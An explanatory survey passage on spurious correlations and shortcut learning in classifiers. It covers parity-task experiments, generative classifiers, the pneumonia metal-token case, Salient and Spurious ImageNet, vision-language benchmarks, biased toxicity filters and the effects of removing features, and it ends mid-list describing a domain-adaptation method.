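In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) found cases where, contrary to expectation, making a shortcut more predictive made a model rely on it less. Their main task uses sequences of five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the label is whether the sum is odd or even. The shortcut is whether the largest number is odd or even. For 3, 8, 14, 1 and 7, the sum (33) is odd but the largest number (14) is even, so the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

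The ratio r is the share of training examples in which the shortcut gives the right answer, so at r = 0.5 it is no better than a coin toss. Chou and Hoang trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models. Each layer of a transformer has one or more attention heads, which let the network combine information from different positions in the sequence. They trained each network on 16,384 examples and, at regular checks during training, tested it on 2,048 others in which the shortcut was always wrong. They counted a run as generalising if the network got all 2,048 right at any check. Each percentage below is based on 30 runs.

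| Network | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

As the usual account would suggest, the one-layer, one-head networks trained at r = 0.9 learned the shortcut almost at once and never learned the sum. The two-layer networks also learned the shortcut first, but many later learned the sum.

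The shortcut can't have caused the failures at r = 0.5, because it carries no information about the label at that value. The odd-or-even rule for a sum is hard to learn, and the two-layer, two-head networks never fully learned it from balanced data. This result also conflicts with the formula for harmful features. The shortcut counts as harmful for these networks because breaking its link to the label makes the training task harder, yet they passed the test more often when the link was strong.

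Chou and Hoang explain the reversal by *shortcut saturation*. Training adjusts a network's weights according to the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would change the error. Once the network has learned the shortcut, it makes almost no error on the examples that agree with it, so those examples contribute very little gradient. The minority of examples that conflict with the shortcut still produce large errors, and if the network has enough capacity, training on them could build a second mechanism that computes the sum.

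If the network's confidence in the shortcut matches its reliability of 90%, each agreeing example leaves an error of 0.1 and each conflicting example an error of 0.9, a ratio of nine to one. Since agreeing examples are nine times as common, the two groups would have about equal total influence on training. The measured ratio was 8.8 in the one-layer, one-head networks, which remained stuck, and 16.8 in the two-layer, two-head networks. But these measurements come from the end of training, so they can't show that a larger ratio came before the improvement.

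Other evidence fits the explanation without proving it. Among two-layer, two-head networks at r = 0.9, those that generalised finished with 22% of their attention on the largest number in a sample sequence, compared with 62% for those that didn't. Chou and Hoang describe these findings as correlations and leave direct interventions to future work. Nobody has yet tested whether forcing attention away from the largest number makes a network learn the sum.

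The tasks are also synthetic, and the results vary between them. When the numbers ranged from 0 to 10, the two-layer, two-head networks generalised in all ten runs, even at r = 0.5. When the label was the remainder after dividing the sum by 3 and the shortcut was the largest number, a one-layer network did best, at 50%, and no two-layer network exceeded 27%. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head runs at r = 0.9 reached a perfect score, but 15 of those later lost it.

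Earlier theory suggested the opposite, that spurious features hinder learning of the core feature. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) studied a similar odd-or-even problem in which the core and spurious features use separate parts of the input. If the two features agree in a share λ of the examples, a network that has already learned the spurious feature receives only 4λ(1 − λ) of the gradient it would otherwise have for learning the core one. At λ = 0.9, that is 36%. With unlimited data, the networks eventually learned the core feature even at λ = 0.99, but more slowly. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that a number of examples that is enough to learn the rule "exactly one of these two inputs is on" becomes insufficient when a simple spurious cue is present.

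A difference between the tasks may explain the disagreement. In Chou and Hoang's task, the largest number is one of the five in the sum, so learning whether it is odd is a step towards the correct rule. In Qiu and colleagues' task, the correct rule does not use the spurious inputs. If this difference is the reason, a strong shortcut would help only when it shares part of its computation with the core feature. Recognizing grass, for example, shares very little computation with recognizing the shape of a cow. Chou and Hoang did not test this explanation.

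### Changing what the model learns to predict

Ordinary classifiers learn p(y | x), the probability of each label given the input. When the grass is enough to identify most cows, the error on those pictures becomes small, leaving little gradient for learning about the animal. Chou and Hoang consider this loss of gradient useful in larger networks. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, regard it as the problem and change the training objective to avoid it.

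A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the probability of the whole input given the label, then uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable label. To model the whole input well, it has to model the cow as well as the grass. For images, Li and colleagues trained diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures, and chose the label with which the model removed noise most accurately. For text, they chose the label that made the words most probable.

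They compared these models with ordinary classifiers on five benchmarks, training all the models from scratch. For the tissue slides, accuracy under shift means accuracy at a hospital not seen in training. For the satellite images, it means accuracy in a later period, in the region where the model does worst. For the other three benchmarks, it means worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of label and cue where the model does worst.

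| Benchmark | Familiar data: ordinary | Familiar data: generative | Under shift: ordinary | Under shift: generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

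The generative classifiers also beat three methods designed to counter spurious features, though on CelebA they beat the best of the three by only half a point.

In the image comparisons, the diffusion models had a different architecture and many more weights, as well as a different objective. Larger ordinary networks did no better on Waterbirds, so size is an unlikely explanation. The cleanest test is on CivilComments, where Li and colleagues trained the same architecture on both objectives. Worst-group accuracy rose from 35.7% with the ordinary classifier to 61.4% with the generative one, while accuracy on familiar data fell from 91.4% to 79.8%. Teaching the ordinary classifier to predict the text as well, without conditioning on the label, made almost no difference, so the benefit seems to come from modelling the text separately for each label.

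Simulations by Li and colleagues suggest that generative training favours features that vary little among examples with the same label, whether or not they are core features. When the core feature had a standard deviation of 0.15, the generative method relied very little on the spurious feature after only 16 examples, whereas the ordinary method took thousands to reach that point. When they raised it to 0.6, the generative method did worse than the ordinary one on both familiar and shifted data. Generative training therefore suits images of animals with clear outlines on varied backgrounds, but it might not suit images of blurred animals on uniform grass.

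### Easy cues that remain reliable

All these test results depend on whether the researchers removed the shortcut, reversed it, or concentrated on cases where it gave the wrong answer. Murali and colleagues include the change to the data in their definition of a spurious feature. Without that condition, their inequality would count far too many features as spurious, because breaking the link between a cow's outline and its label also makes the task harder, as does breaking the link between moonlight and the tide.

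Hermann and colleagues' shortcut bias avoids part of this problem. It compares the model with the best classifier for the training distribution, so a biased model can lose accuracy even on familiar data. But reliance on a cue counts as bias only when it exceeds what that distribution justifies. The most accurate rule for the coloured digits uses colour alone, so a network that did the same would have no shortcut bias.

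The chest drains show that these measures don't determine whether a shortcut is harmful. A hospital that wants to sort old X-rays by diagnosis may find a model that detects drains useful, as long as drains stay correlated with the diagnosis in its records. A hospital that wants to find patients with untreated collapsed lungs needs a model that works when there is no drain. The network's prediction depth on the same images would be identical in both hospitals.

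## Spurious as judged by people

People have to decide whether a chest drain is an acceptable cue, and the answer depends on what the model is for. Bell and Wang reviewed how researchers make such decisions and found four common reasons for calling a correlation spurious, none of which is causal.

### Four grounds for calling a correlation spurious

Bell and Wang searched the Semantic Scholar database for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and kept the 713 papers that had at least one citation and a free PDF. They drew 200 at random and discarded low-quality preprints and irrelevant papers, such as those about "shortcut connections" in neural networks, which left 49. Adding 16 frequently cited works from the bibliographies brought the total to 65. They each read and coded these papers separately, then compared their readings and revised the categories together. With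 a research assistant, they later screened the other 513 papers and found 222 that qualified, for a final total of 287.

| Ground | Models should use correlations that... | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisability | hold on unseen data | 126 (44%) |
| Relevance | are relevant to the task | 104 (36%) |
| Harmfulness | are not socially or ethically harmful | 80 (28%) |
| Human-likeness | a person would use for the same task | 53 (18%) |

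A paper can count under more than one ground. Only 12 papers (4%) used a causal definition. The counts are based on what researchers wrote, often to motivate a new method, and their experiments may measure something else. Bell and Wang do not consider the list complete.

The relevance and human-likeness tests can conflict over a feature as ordinary as fur. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) describes a network that examines small patches of a picture and ignores how they are arranged. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, its top five answers included the correct class for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures. A standard network, VGG-16, scored 90.1% on intact pictures and still scored 79.4% after a program had scrambled them into textures, which people find much harder to recognise. A model that relies on the texture of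 a cat's fur passes the relevance test because the fur is part of the cat, but it fails the human-likeness test if people recognise cats mainly by their shape.

### A metal token in a chest X-ray

Bell and Wang illustrate the four grounds with a well-known medical case. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They tested it on other patients from both sources and on patients from a third hospital system, in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

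The network's AUC was 0.931 on the two training hospitals together and 0.815 in Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test data. The network scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, so telling the hospitals apart probably accounted for much of its success on the combined data.

A second network, trained to identify the hospital an image came from, was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from each of these two hospitals. Heatmaps showed it responding to a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Bell and Wang describe the pneumonia network as detecting this token, but Zech and colleagues observed this only in the network that identified hospitals. Even that network did not need the token, since about 36 of 49 regions in a sample of NIH images were each enough to identify the hospital with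 at least 95% certainty. The token is therefore best treated as one example of the many image features that reveal the hospital.

Zech and colleagues tested whether pneumonia networks use such traces by drawing several sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, but the rate at each hospital varied between sets. When the rate was 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on patients from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on patients from Indiana.

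Suppose a pneumonia network does use the token. By the relevance criterion, the token is spurious because it is not part of the patient's lungs. By the generalisability criterion, whether it is spurious depends on where the network is deployed. The token helps on new patients from the same two hospitals but is misleading in Indiana. If the network serves a single hospital that uses one kind of token, every image has the same token, so it cannot help rank the patients.

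It is unclear whether the network's use of the metal token is human-like. No radiologist would diagnose pneumonia from a piece of metal, but doctors do consider a patient's history and circumstances, and one who knows that a third of a hospital's X-rays show pneumonia may reasonably suspect it sooner. That doctor uses the same information as the network, the hospital's pneumonia rate, but gets it from another source. Whether the token is harmful depends on how the prediction is used. A patient with pneumonia at the low-prevalence hospital may wait longer for treatment because of a lower score, whereas a researcher sorting old images may harm nobody.

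The use of a portable scanner is a clearer example of a cue that can generalise and still be judged spurious. Mount Sinai uses portable scanners for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. If other hospitals do the same, a portable scan will indicate a higher risk of pneumonia in all of them, and the cue will generalise. But it is still irrelevant to what the lungs look like, and it gives the doctor who ordered the scan little new information. Zech and colleagues warn that models using such cues "may even generalize well but ultimately have limited clinical utility".

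### Asking people to mark the features

Researchers can test relevance by asking people which features belong to an object. Singla and Feizi (2021) did this for 232 ImageNet classes in *Salient ImageNet*. They call a feature spurious if it tends to occur with the object but is not part of it.

The candidate features were single neurons in a network trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to its input. This kind of network was used because its neurons often respond to patterns that people can recognise. The candidates for each class were the five neurons that contributed most, on average, to the network's score for that class. Five paid online workers judged each neuron. They saw a description of the class, the pictures that activated the neuron most, heatmaps of where it responded, and versions of the pictures that exaggerated the pattern. Each worker said whether the neuron responded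 to the main object, a separate object or the background, and a feature counted as spurious if most workers chose either of the last two. The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features spurious. For three classes (space bar, miniskirt and seat belt), all five features were spurious.

Workers' judgments of which attributes were spurious depended on the wording of the question. Singla and Feizi first defined a spurious attribute as one that someone could remove without changing the label. Workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, because a dog is still recognisable without them. When the question became whether the attribute is part of the object, limbs counted as core. The first wording resembles the counterfactual edits that researchers use on text, so a causal-sounding test and a test of definition can classify the same attribute differently.

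Singla and Feizi next added noise to the marked regions to see which ones a standard ResNet-50 relied on. For drakes (male ducks), its accuracy was 95.4% on intact pictures. Noise in any spurious region, such as the water, lowered it by at least 41.5 points, while noise in any core region, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Drakes are an extreme case; across all the classes, the four standard networks tested lost about as much accuracy from noise in core regions as in spurious ones.

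Some of the differences between regions also come from the amount of noise, since larger regions receive more of it. For bramblings, a kind of finch, noise in the spurious feature initially lowered accuracy by 32 points more than noise in the core feature. When Singla and Feizi matched the total noise, the difference shrank to 12 points. For house finches, the order reverses in the published figures, and accuracy falls by 60 points for the core feature and 25 for the spurious one. Singla and Feizi nevertheless report similar trends overall after matching.

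*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the annotation to all 1,000 classes, and workers judged 630 of 5,000 class-feature pairs to be spurious. They judged one neuron, which probably detects mountains, to be spurious for ibexes, marmots and skis but core for valleys and volcanoes. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the label. Singla and colleagues also accept that a spurious feature can be useful. For example, a bright flame is good evidence of a matchstick even when it hides the matchstick completely.

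### A tench and the hands that hold it

What counts as part of the object depends on the available labels. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet photograph of an angler posing with a tench, a large freshwater fish. The correct label is "tench", and the label set also includes "sturgeon" and "scuba diver", but not "angler" or "person". Brendel and Bethge found that their networks often identified tench by fingers against a greenish background, because the photographs typically show someone holding up the fish.

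With this label set, only the pixels of the fish are relevant and the fingers are spurious. If the task were to find people who have caught a fish, which may be closer to why the photo was taken, the fingers would be relevant too. The label set also affects what a network has to learn. If no label fits a picture of empty hands, the test contains no such pictures, so a network that would label them "tench" scores no worse. If "person" were added as a label, the test could include these pictures, and the network would get them wrong.

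### When the cue alone triggers the class

Someone might not mind that a network looks at the fingers, so long as there is a fish in the picture. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, accordingly use a narrower criterion. A spurious feature is harmful if it is enough to trigger the class when the object is absent. (Murali and colleagues use "harmful" differently, for spurious features that are easier to learn than the core feature.)

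The main example from Neuhaus and colleagues is the hummingbird. About 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird pictures clearly show a bird feeder, and another 15% show part of one. A classifier should answer "hummingbird" only when a picture contains a hummingbird, but the networks they tested behaved more as if the class included every picture with a hummingbird or a feeder. The networks answered "hummingbird" for feeders with no birds, and even for feeders with bees on them, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. The ordinary test set does little to reveal this error, because the feeders in ImageNet come with hummingbirds.

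A harmful feature can also occur with two classes. Water jets appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats in the training data, so networks label many fountains as fireboats. This error does lower ordinary test accuracy.

To find such features, Neuhaus and colleagues used a robust network similar to Singla and Feizi's, but examined combinations of neurons. They multiplied each neuron's output by its weight for the class, then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which pictures of that class vary most. One direction might separate hummingbirds at feeders from hummingbirds in flight. For each of the top 128 directions, a program altered a plain grey image until the image strongly activated that direction. The researchers kept the ten directions whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class.

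A person then looked at these images, along with heatmaps and the five training pictures that most strongly activated each direction. A direction counted as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the object, the training pictures consistently showed the same thing, and the heatmaps mostly missed the object. Labelling all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours and produced 337 candidates. A second person checked these, leaving 322 in 233 classes. Annotators can reject only the features they are shown, and when Neuhaus and colleagues examined the robust network from Singla and Feizi's study, its five leading hummingbird neurons did not reveal the feeder.

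Finally, the team tested the features on real photographs. For each of 100 features, they collected 75 pictures that showed the feature but not the object, and called the collection Spurious ImageNet. A classifier's score is its AUC for distinguishing pictures of the class from pictures of the feature alone, so a classifier that ignores the feature should score close to 1.

| Network | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Mean score on Spurious ImageNet |
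|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 |

ImageNet-21k is a larger collection with far more classes, including bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus (a cue for koalas). Networks first trained on it relied less on the cues, as we would expect if giving feeders their own label stops networks from treating them as evidence for hummingbirds. But ImageNet-21k also contains many more pictures, which may explain part of the improvement. Some classes, such as flagpoles and bookshops, were still strongly affected.

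The team made the test deliberately hard by including only pictures that at least two of four chosen classifiers had already misclassified. These scores therefore do not measure how often classifiers misclassify pictures of empty feeders in everyday use.

*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) uses the same criterion of harm, but its test pictures always contain a dog. In one version, most bulldogs in the training data are in a desert and most labradors are on dirt, and the test swaps the two backgrounds. A ResNet-18 trained in the ordinary way scored 72%. Each of these test pictures shows a different breed from the one usually seen against that background in training, so the network could identify the dog correctly here and still label an empty desert "bulldog".

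### Vision-language models

Newer evidence concerns vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. Nobody can list every correlation in the datasets they learn from, so *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) started from a model's errors. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions incorrectly. The researchers then asked GPT-4o which of these errors came from a spurious cue, and it selected 1,717. The prompt was rather leading, as it described the error as "most likely due to spurious correlation". Human reviewers accepted only 194 of the 1,717.

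An umbrella, for example, may lead a model to answer that the weather is rainy when the sun is plainly shining. For each of the 194 cases, an image generator produced ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. Yang and colleagues kept a case if the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points for at least one of three models. The 124 surviving cases form the SpuriVerse benchmark, on which they tested 15 models. Four of these show the pattern:

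| Model | Original pictures with the cue | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models scored below random guessing on the original pictures. GPT-4o's score means little, because the benchmark consists of questions it had got wrong. The other models' scores are more informative, though questions that one strong model gets wrong are probably hard for other reasons too. The ordinary questions are a random sample from the same sources and do not match the cue questions in difficulty, so the difference between the columns overstates the effect of the cues. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

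Warning GPT-4o about spurious features helped somewhat, raising its accuracy on the original pictures from 16% to 42% in a separate run. Further training on generated pictures with cues helped more, raising a small Qwen model's accuracy from 35.2% to 78.4% on kinds of cue it had not seen before. However, its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. Yang and colleagues suggest that models depend on shortcuts for part of their normal performance. Alternatively, training only on misleading pictures may have taught the model to avoid the obvious answer, even when it was right. Mixing in ordinary questions during training reduced this drop, leaving accuracy at 64.8% on the cue pictures and 74.5% on ordinary questions.

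The human reviewers' idea of a spurious cue was also broad. One category in the benchmark is visual resemblance, such as mistaking a mannequin for a real person. Many people would simply call this misidentifying the object, and it is hard to see which part of the mannequin is the spurious feature.

### Stable correlations that harm people

Some correlations do harm even when they hold exactly as they did in training, unlike the one between feeders and hummingbirds, which misleads a model when the feeder is empty. Bell and Wang give the example of detecting toxic comments. Much online abuse targets minority groups, so words such as "gay" and "lesbian" do predict toxicity. A filter that learns this correlation will penalise harmless comments by and about these groups. Bell and Wang cite Dias Oliva and colleagues, who found that such systems often rated neutral identity words as highly toxic.

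Some invented numbers show how the harm arises without any distribution shift. Suppose that on every platform, 30% of comments mentioning a certain group are abusive, compared with 10% of all other comments. A comment contains some rude wording that is three times as common in abusive comments as in harmless ones, whether or not they mention the group. If it does not mention the group, the odds that it is abusive are

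3 × (0.1 / 0.9) = 1/3,

a probability of 25%. If it does, they are

3 × (0.3 / 0.7) = 9/7,

a probability of about 56%. A filter that deletes whatever is more likely than not to be abusive keeps the first comment and deletes the second. Both probabilities are correct, and the rule makes as few errors as possible given this information. Yet 44% of the deleted comments of this kind are harmless, and all of them mention the group.

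The identity word would pass a stability test, since its relation to the label is the same on every platform. It might also pass a causal test, because changing the word can change the correct label. "They should not be allowed to teach" may be a complaint about unqualified staff or an attack on gay people, depending on who "they" are. Counterfactual invariance would protect the harmless comments, but someone would first have to decide that group identity should not matter, and a model that ignored identity completely would miss this attack. Comparing accuracy between groups, as worst-group accuracy does, also requires someone to choose the groups.

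Occupational images raise a similar problem. An image generator may return mostly women when asked for a nurse and mostly men when asked for a chief executive. Most nurses worldwide are women and most heads of large American companies are men, so the correlation is fairly stable. It may also be causal, with gender affecting careers through upbringing and hiring. Suppose nine in ten nurses are women. Comparing the model's images with that proportion would reveal an exaggeration if they showed only women, but no discrepancy if nine in ten showed women. Bell and Wang argue that the developer then has to choose between showing the world as it is and showing it as it could be.

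However, using a sensitive attribute isn't always harmful. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 95% of the people with blond hair are women, and networks trained to recognise hair colour tend to use gender as a cue. Researchers call this correlation spurious because gender is a protected attribute, but Bell and Wang doubt that it does significant representational harm. Whether it counts as spurious therefore depends on whether the criterion is sensitivity or harm. The annotation in Salient ImageNet wouldn't help apply either criterion, since Singla and Feizi acknowledge that it may miss attributes such as gender and race, which aren't confined to a particular part of the picture that a heatmap could highlight.

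### Are these definitions too subjective?

Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder". A critic could take this as a reason to abandon such definitions, because if a feature is spurious whenever a researcher dislikes it, nobody can be wrong to call it spurious. The example of the dog's limbs supports this objection, since the wording of a questionnaire changed whether they counted as spurious. Definitions based on human-likeness are especially open to the objection. Bell and Wang point out that much psychology research uses participants from Western, educated and rich societies, and that some findings about visual perception differ elsewhere. Nobody has a complete account of how people see, so a researcher can describe almost any rule as unlike a human's. Many developers also want medical systems to outperform doctors, so it is odd to require that the systems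 resemble them.

People already make such judgements when they define the task, before anyone mentions spurious features. Someone chose "tench" as a label and left out "angler". Human choices also shaped the pneumonia labels. At Mount Sinai, a program marked an X-ray as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a more liberal standard than the other two hospitals used. Zech and colleagues think this explains part of the large difference in prevalence that made the hospital such a useful cue. Training data alone cannot replace these judgements, because countless functions fit the data perfectly and the developer wants only some of them.

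This reply is convincing up to a point, but some judgements are still better than others. If a team writes down its standard, other people can check its verdicts. They can check, for example, whether a network labels an empty feeder a hummingbird, or whether four out of five workers place a feature outside the object. They can't do this if the team never states its standard or chooses it after seeing the results. Bell and Wang find that researchers rarely say which distributions a correlation should generalise to, and that they typically investigate spuriousness only after a model fails on a test set. A team that waits for a failure will not notice a correlation that causes none on its test set, such as the one between bird feeders and hummingbirds.

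## Removing an unstable feature, or adapting how it is used

A team that judges a cue spurious can remove it, for instance by masking identity terms in comments or cutting out backgrounds, but removal often lowers accuracy on familiar data, as training on random backgrounds did. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab gives three reasons for this drop, each with its own remedy. First, the core features may be too noisy to identify the label on their own, as when an animal is blurred, and sharper data would help. Second, removal may also damage the core features. In one sports photograph, erasing the signs of the athlete's gender also spoiled the weights and the bar, so more careful removal is needed. Third, a model trained on too few examples has to extrapolate to kinds of input missing from its training data, and removing a cue changes how it extrapolates, a problem that more varied data would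 reduce.

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, isolate the effect of having too few training examples. They assume that the core features determine the label exactly and that a developer can remove the spurious feature without changing them, so a loss of accuracy cannot come from label noise or from damage to the core features.

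### A cue that adds no information

A model is *overparameterised* if it has more adjustable weights than training examples. Many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly, and the training algorithm determines which set the model learns. In linear regression, gradient descent that starts from zero finds the *minimum-norm* solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Khani and Liang use this solution as a simple stand-in for what happens in deep networks.

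Suppose there are two core features, z₁ and z₂, and a spurious feature s = z₁ + z₂. The only training example has z = (1, 0), so s = 1, and its target is 2. Without s, the minimum-norm model puts a weight of 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂, so its squared weights add up to 4. With s, it puts a weight of 1 on z₁, 0 on z₂ and 1 on s, so they add up to 2. Both models fit the training example. For a new input z = (0, 1), where s is again 1, the model with s predicts 1 and the model without it predicts 0.

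| True target at z = (0, 1) | Squared error with s | Squared error without s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 4 | 1 |

Removing s raises the error if the truth is 1 and lowers it if the truth is −1. Since s is the sum of the core features, it adds no information about an input. Including it only changes how the model treats z₂, which was zero in the training example. Without s, the model gives z₂ no effect on the target. With s, it gives z₂ an effect in the same direction as z₂'s effect on s. The training data can't show which treatment is right.

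Khani and Liang derive the exact condition under which removal raises the error. Split each test input into a part that is a combination of training examples and a remainder, which lies in directions that the training data never covered. Let a be the remainder's contribution to the true target, b its contribution to s, and w the weight that the model gives to s. Both models handle the covered part perfectly, so the model without s is wrong by a and the model with s is wrong by a − w·b. Removal therefore raises the average squared error exactly when

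w² · E[b²] < 2w · E[a·b]

where E is the average over test inputs. In words, removal does harm if the relation between the cue and the target in the unseen directions resembles the one the model found in training. It helps if that relation is reversed or much weaker. In the example, w and b are both 1, so the condition is 1 < 2 when the truth is 1 and 1 < −2 when it is −1.

Because the averages depend on the test inputs, the same removal can help one group of people and hurt another. In a version with three core features, the true target is 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and the cue is s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. After training on z = (1, 0, 0), the model gives s a weight of 1, so it behaves as if z₂ had a weight of 2, which is correct, and z₃ a weight of −2, which is badly wrong. Removing s raises the error for a group whose members differ mainly in z₂ and lowers it for one whose members differ mainly in z₃. (A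 sentence in the paper states these outcomes the other way round, but its general condition gives this result.)

### Why balanced data are not enough

A common precaution is to collect balanced data, in which each value of the cue occurs equally often with each label. Khani and Liang prove that balance guarantees neither that a model will ignore the cue nor that removing the cue will help. For almost any list of cue values and labels, including perfectly balanced ones, they can choose the core features so that removing the cue raises the error on one test set and lowers it on another, even though both test sets have the same cue values and labels as the training data.

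A small calculation shows how a model can come to use a balanced cue. Take four training examples in which the label y and the cue s are each 1 or −1, in all four combinations, and suppose the core features of the four examples are at right angles to one another. Khani and Liang's formula for the weight on the cue then becomes

w = Σ (sᵢyᵢ / ‖zᵢ‖²) / (1 + Σ (sᵢ² / ‖zᵢ‖²))

where ‖zᵢ‖ is the length of the core features of example i. If all four lengths are equal, the terms in the numerator cancel and w is 0. But suppose ‖zᵢ‖² is 1 when the cue agrees with the label and 4 when it does not. Then w is 1.5/3.5, or about 0.43. Faint core features need large weights to produce the right answer, so the model saves more by using the cue on those examples. Something similar might happen in a balanced set of photographs if the animals in their usual surroundings stood farther from the camera.

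In another of their examples, the cue and the label take exactly the same values in training and test, so the relation between them is stable, yet removing the cue lowers the total squared error from 1.89 to 1. A test for instability measures only that relation, so a developer can't use it to determine whether removing a cue will help a model trained on limited data.

### Earrings, lipstick and toxic comments

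Removal had similarly uneven effects on real networks, which are nonlinear. In one experiment, Khani and Liang trained a small network on 1,000 labelled CelebA photographs to predict whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick. The spurious feature was whether the person wore earrings, which the network received as a separate input alongside the pixels. The table gives average accuracies over 50 runs. Its last column shows a third model, which combines removal with a method called robust self-training.

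| Group | Share of photographs | With the earring input | Without it | Without it, after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

Removing the earrings input lowered overall accuracy by one percentage point but raised the worst group's accuracy by almost 26 points. The first network had relied heavily on that input. When the researchers set it to whichever value worsened the prediction more for each photograph, accuracy fell from 83.5% to 66.7%. The earrings were still visible in the photographs, though, so the second network, which lacked the input, could still have learned to detect them.

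Khani and Liang replaced 17 identity terms in online comments with a placeholder and trained a model on 500 labelled examples. Overall accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. The largest gap in accuracy between identity terms shrank from 20.5 to 1.8 points on harmless comments and from 70.1 to 28.4 points on toxic ones. Accuracy changed most for comments containing "gay", rising 19 points on harmless ones and falling 40 points on toxic ones.

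Some of this loss is unavoidable, because whether a comment is toxic can depend on which group it mentions, and the placeholder hides the group. Some of it may reflect questionable labels rather than a worse model. The annotators had marked "username is gay" as toxic, for example, so a model that classifies it as non-toxic is scored as wrong.

Removing one cue can also make a model depend more on another. In the linear theory, the model divides weight between two cues that were correlated in training, and removing one shifts some of its weight to the other. In one example, the remaining cue's weight rises from 2/3 to 1. The effect was weak in the celebrity photographs. When Khani and Liang removed hair colour from a network that also used earrings, its accuracy on people with earrings but no lipstick fell from 37.0% to 33.3%.

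### Robust self-training

If removing the cue lowers accuracy because the training data are too narrow, unlabelled data can help recover some of the loss. In robust self-training, a developer trains a model that uses the cue, then has it label a large collection of unlabelled inputs. The developer then trains a second model, which never receives the cue, on both the original and the new labels.

In the example with two core features, suppose the unlabelled data include z = (0, 1), which the model with s labels 1. The second model is then trained to predict 2 for (1, 0) and 1 for (0, 1), so it learns weights of 2 and 1 on the core features and matches the first model everywhere. Khani and Liang prove that this works in general for the linear case, given enough varied unlabelled inputs. The second model does not use s, so changing s afterwards does not affect it. But it makes the same mistakes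 as the first model. If the true target at (0, 1) is −1, both models have a squared error of 4 there.

On the photographs, self-training recovered most of the lost percentage point of accuracy and kept nearly all the improvement for people with only earrings. On the comments, it raised accuracy from 89.0% to 89.6%, still below the original 90.1%. The remaining gap is understandable, since a model can't learn which group a placeholder stands for from more unlabelled comments.

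### Learning what a cue means in a new domain

Robust self-training preserves the predictions of a model that used the cue in the old way. This is no help if the cue's relation to the label has reversed, as colour's has in the test environment of the coloured digits, where the best rule takes the opposite of the colour. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* presents a method, Stable Feature Boosting, that tries to learn the new meaning of an unstable feature without any labels from the new domain. It has five steps:

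1. On the training environments, learn a predictor from stable features, using a penalty such as the one in invariant risk minimisation. Separately, learn a set of unstable features that also help to predict the label.
2. In the new domain, apply the stable predictor to unlabelled inputs. Its outputs serve as provisional labels.
3. Train a new classifier to predict the provisional labels from the unstable features alone.
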